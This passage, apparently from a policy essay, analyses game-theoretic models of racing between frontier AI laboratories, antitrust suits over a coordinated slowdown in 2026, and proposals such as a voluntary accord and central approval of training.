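- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is no longer stable, but a safe pace is.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety improves faster, with *g* at 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Better safety research therefore makes it easier for rivals to hold back, as well as reducing danger directly.

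In one example from the middle range, a leading firm considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed. That small loss is enough to make the leader race if it expects the rival to keep racing.

This result is more hopeful than the 2013 model's, but it depends on the firms recognising the danger. They count only their own lost profits, and a firm that thinks the hazard is low will race. If several firms disagree about the hazard, the most optimistic one may start the race, as in the unilateralist's curse.

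The two models also lead to different conclusions about secrecy. In the 2013 model, it is always safest if no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, a safe pace lasts only if firms discover each other's progress quickly enough. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model use what they know to judge how much risk they need to take, while firms in the newer model can also use it to respond to cheating. The newer model seems closer to an industry in which companies release AI systems every few months and react to one another. However, it covers only two firms, and in a larger group each firm would have more rivals to watch.

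Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, added competitors to the model of a single laboratory that he used to study delays. A laboratory that waits loses some value because its profits come later, and it becomes less likely to win the market. It also counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. With *N* laboratories, each accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least:

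*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving earlier helps a laboratory win the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. Gan sets *κ* so that a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

| Who sets the pace | Fall in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
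|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two rivals | 0.050 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three rivals | 0.083 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four rivals | 0.106 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The row for three rivals is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan chose *κ* to reproduce it. The other rows show what would follow if that scenario were right. When Gan started from a risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule reduced the risk to about 4 per cent.

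With only one laboratory, the formula reduces to *r*, the same as under a common rule. So in this model, three companies under one rule are as cautious as they would be if they merged. This result depends partly on assuming that the industry creates the same total danger at a given pace however many laboratories it has, which leaves out the urn problem. When Gan gave each laboratory its own fixed danger, the total risk rose with every laboratory he added, up to the five he tried.

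An earlier model gives the opposite result for larger groups. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models competitors in an activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown limit. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita found that having more firms increases the danger, so the answer seems to depend on how a model represents the race. The models give stronger support to the claim that a second developer creates pressure to race than to any claim about the difference between three developers and six.

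### More developers, more promises

Adding developers also makes it harder to ensure that safety technologies come first, because every developer has to wait for them. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to wait, the chance that all of them would keep it would be 81 per cent with two developers and 59 per cent with five.

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than all of them slowing down together. If one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic, and expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize,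 and that rivals may speed up if the prize is small. The voluntary delays of 2026 were too short to show which view is right.

Competition law makes it risky for the companies to wait together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, hoping to represent paying customers nationwide. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting the slowdown, and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

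Huamani reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't oppose companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object only to an agreement between rivals. If they are right about the law, companies are free to slow down individually, which achieves least in Gan's model, but need the government's help to slow down together, which achieves most.

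Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver" for some of them, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but thought the companies could start without an exemption. The two men may be talking about different activities. Companies can exchange test methods and publish safety standards without agreeing on how fast to develop AI, while an agreement to limit that pace is much closer to what the subscribers complain about.

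The court hasn't decided whether there was an illegal agreement. In November, a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The companies have kept releasing new models since September, which does little to help the subscribers' case. But a case like this can discourage cooperation long before a court decides it.

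Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that four nonprofit groups sued five AI companies in November, asking a California court to stop them from developing or releasing new models. An order against all five would treat them equally, so none would fall behind the others, but it would not apply to developers elsewhere.

### Several developers under shared rules

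On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have internal teams check the controls, bring in outside auditors, and set up independent board committees to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

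Gan argues that the accord therefore won't slow the race. Even if it led each laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the risk in his model would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would respond by racing harder. With the same safety effort and a common speed rule, the risk would be about 4 per cent. Gan may underrate the accord, because he doesn't model the chance that an auditor stops a particular dangerous system. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether auditors are stopping dangerous systems.

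Hadshar and Davidson suggest a stricter version, in which several companies remain but need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model. The reader who raised the urn objection considers this a form of centralisation, since one body decides who may train what. Hadshar and Davidson disagree because no single project would control the technology. Both views are partly right. The companies would keep separate staff, customers and models, which helps limit the concentration of power. A single decision would also replace several independent ones, which helps limit the unilateralist's curse. The number of draws would fall only if the body sometimes refused, and if it approved a dangerous method, every company might use it.

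Their other suggestion, nearly the reverse, is a single project that would do only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would reduce the number of draws and leave fewer places from which the best model could be stolen. It would do less to limit concentrated power, because the project could keep its strongest model for itself and might one day refuse to share the rest.

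Complete openness would also end the race in Gan's model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign rivals and anyone else with enough computing power would learn the same things, which is how AI Impacts imagines the world becoming vulnerable. Gan leaves out foreign access, so his result is a poor guide to whether companies should publish.

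Approval by a central body seems the best of these options for the next few years, if governments write it into law, apply it to every leading company and let the body limit the speed of development as well as check safety. A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing on one. Its main weakness is that it would not bind foreign developers. The 69 months in Gan's table apply only if no foreign developer catches up in the meantime. If a rival abroad limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule in the same model still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.
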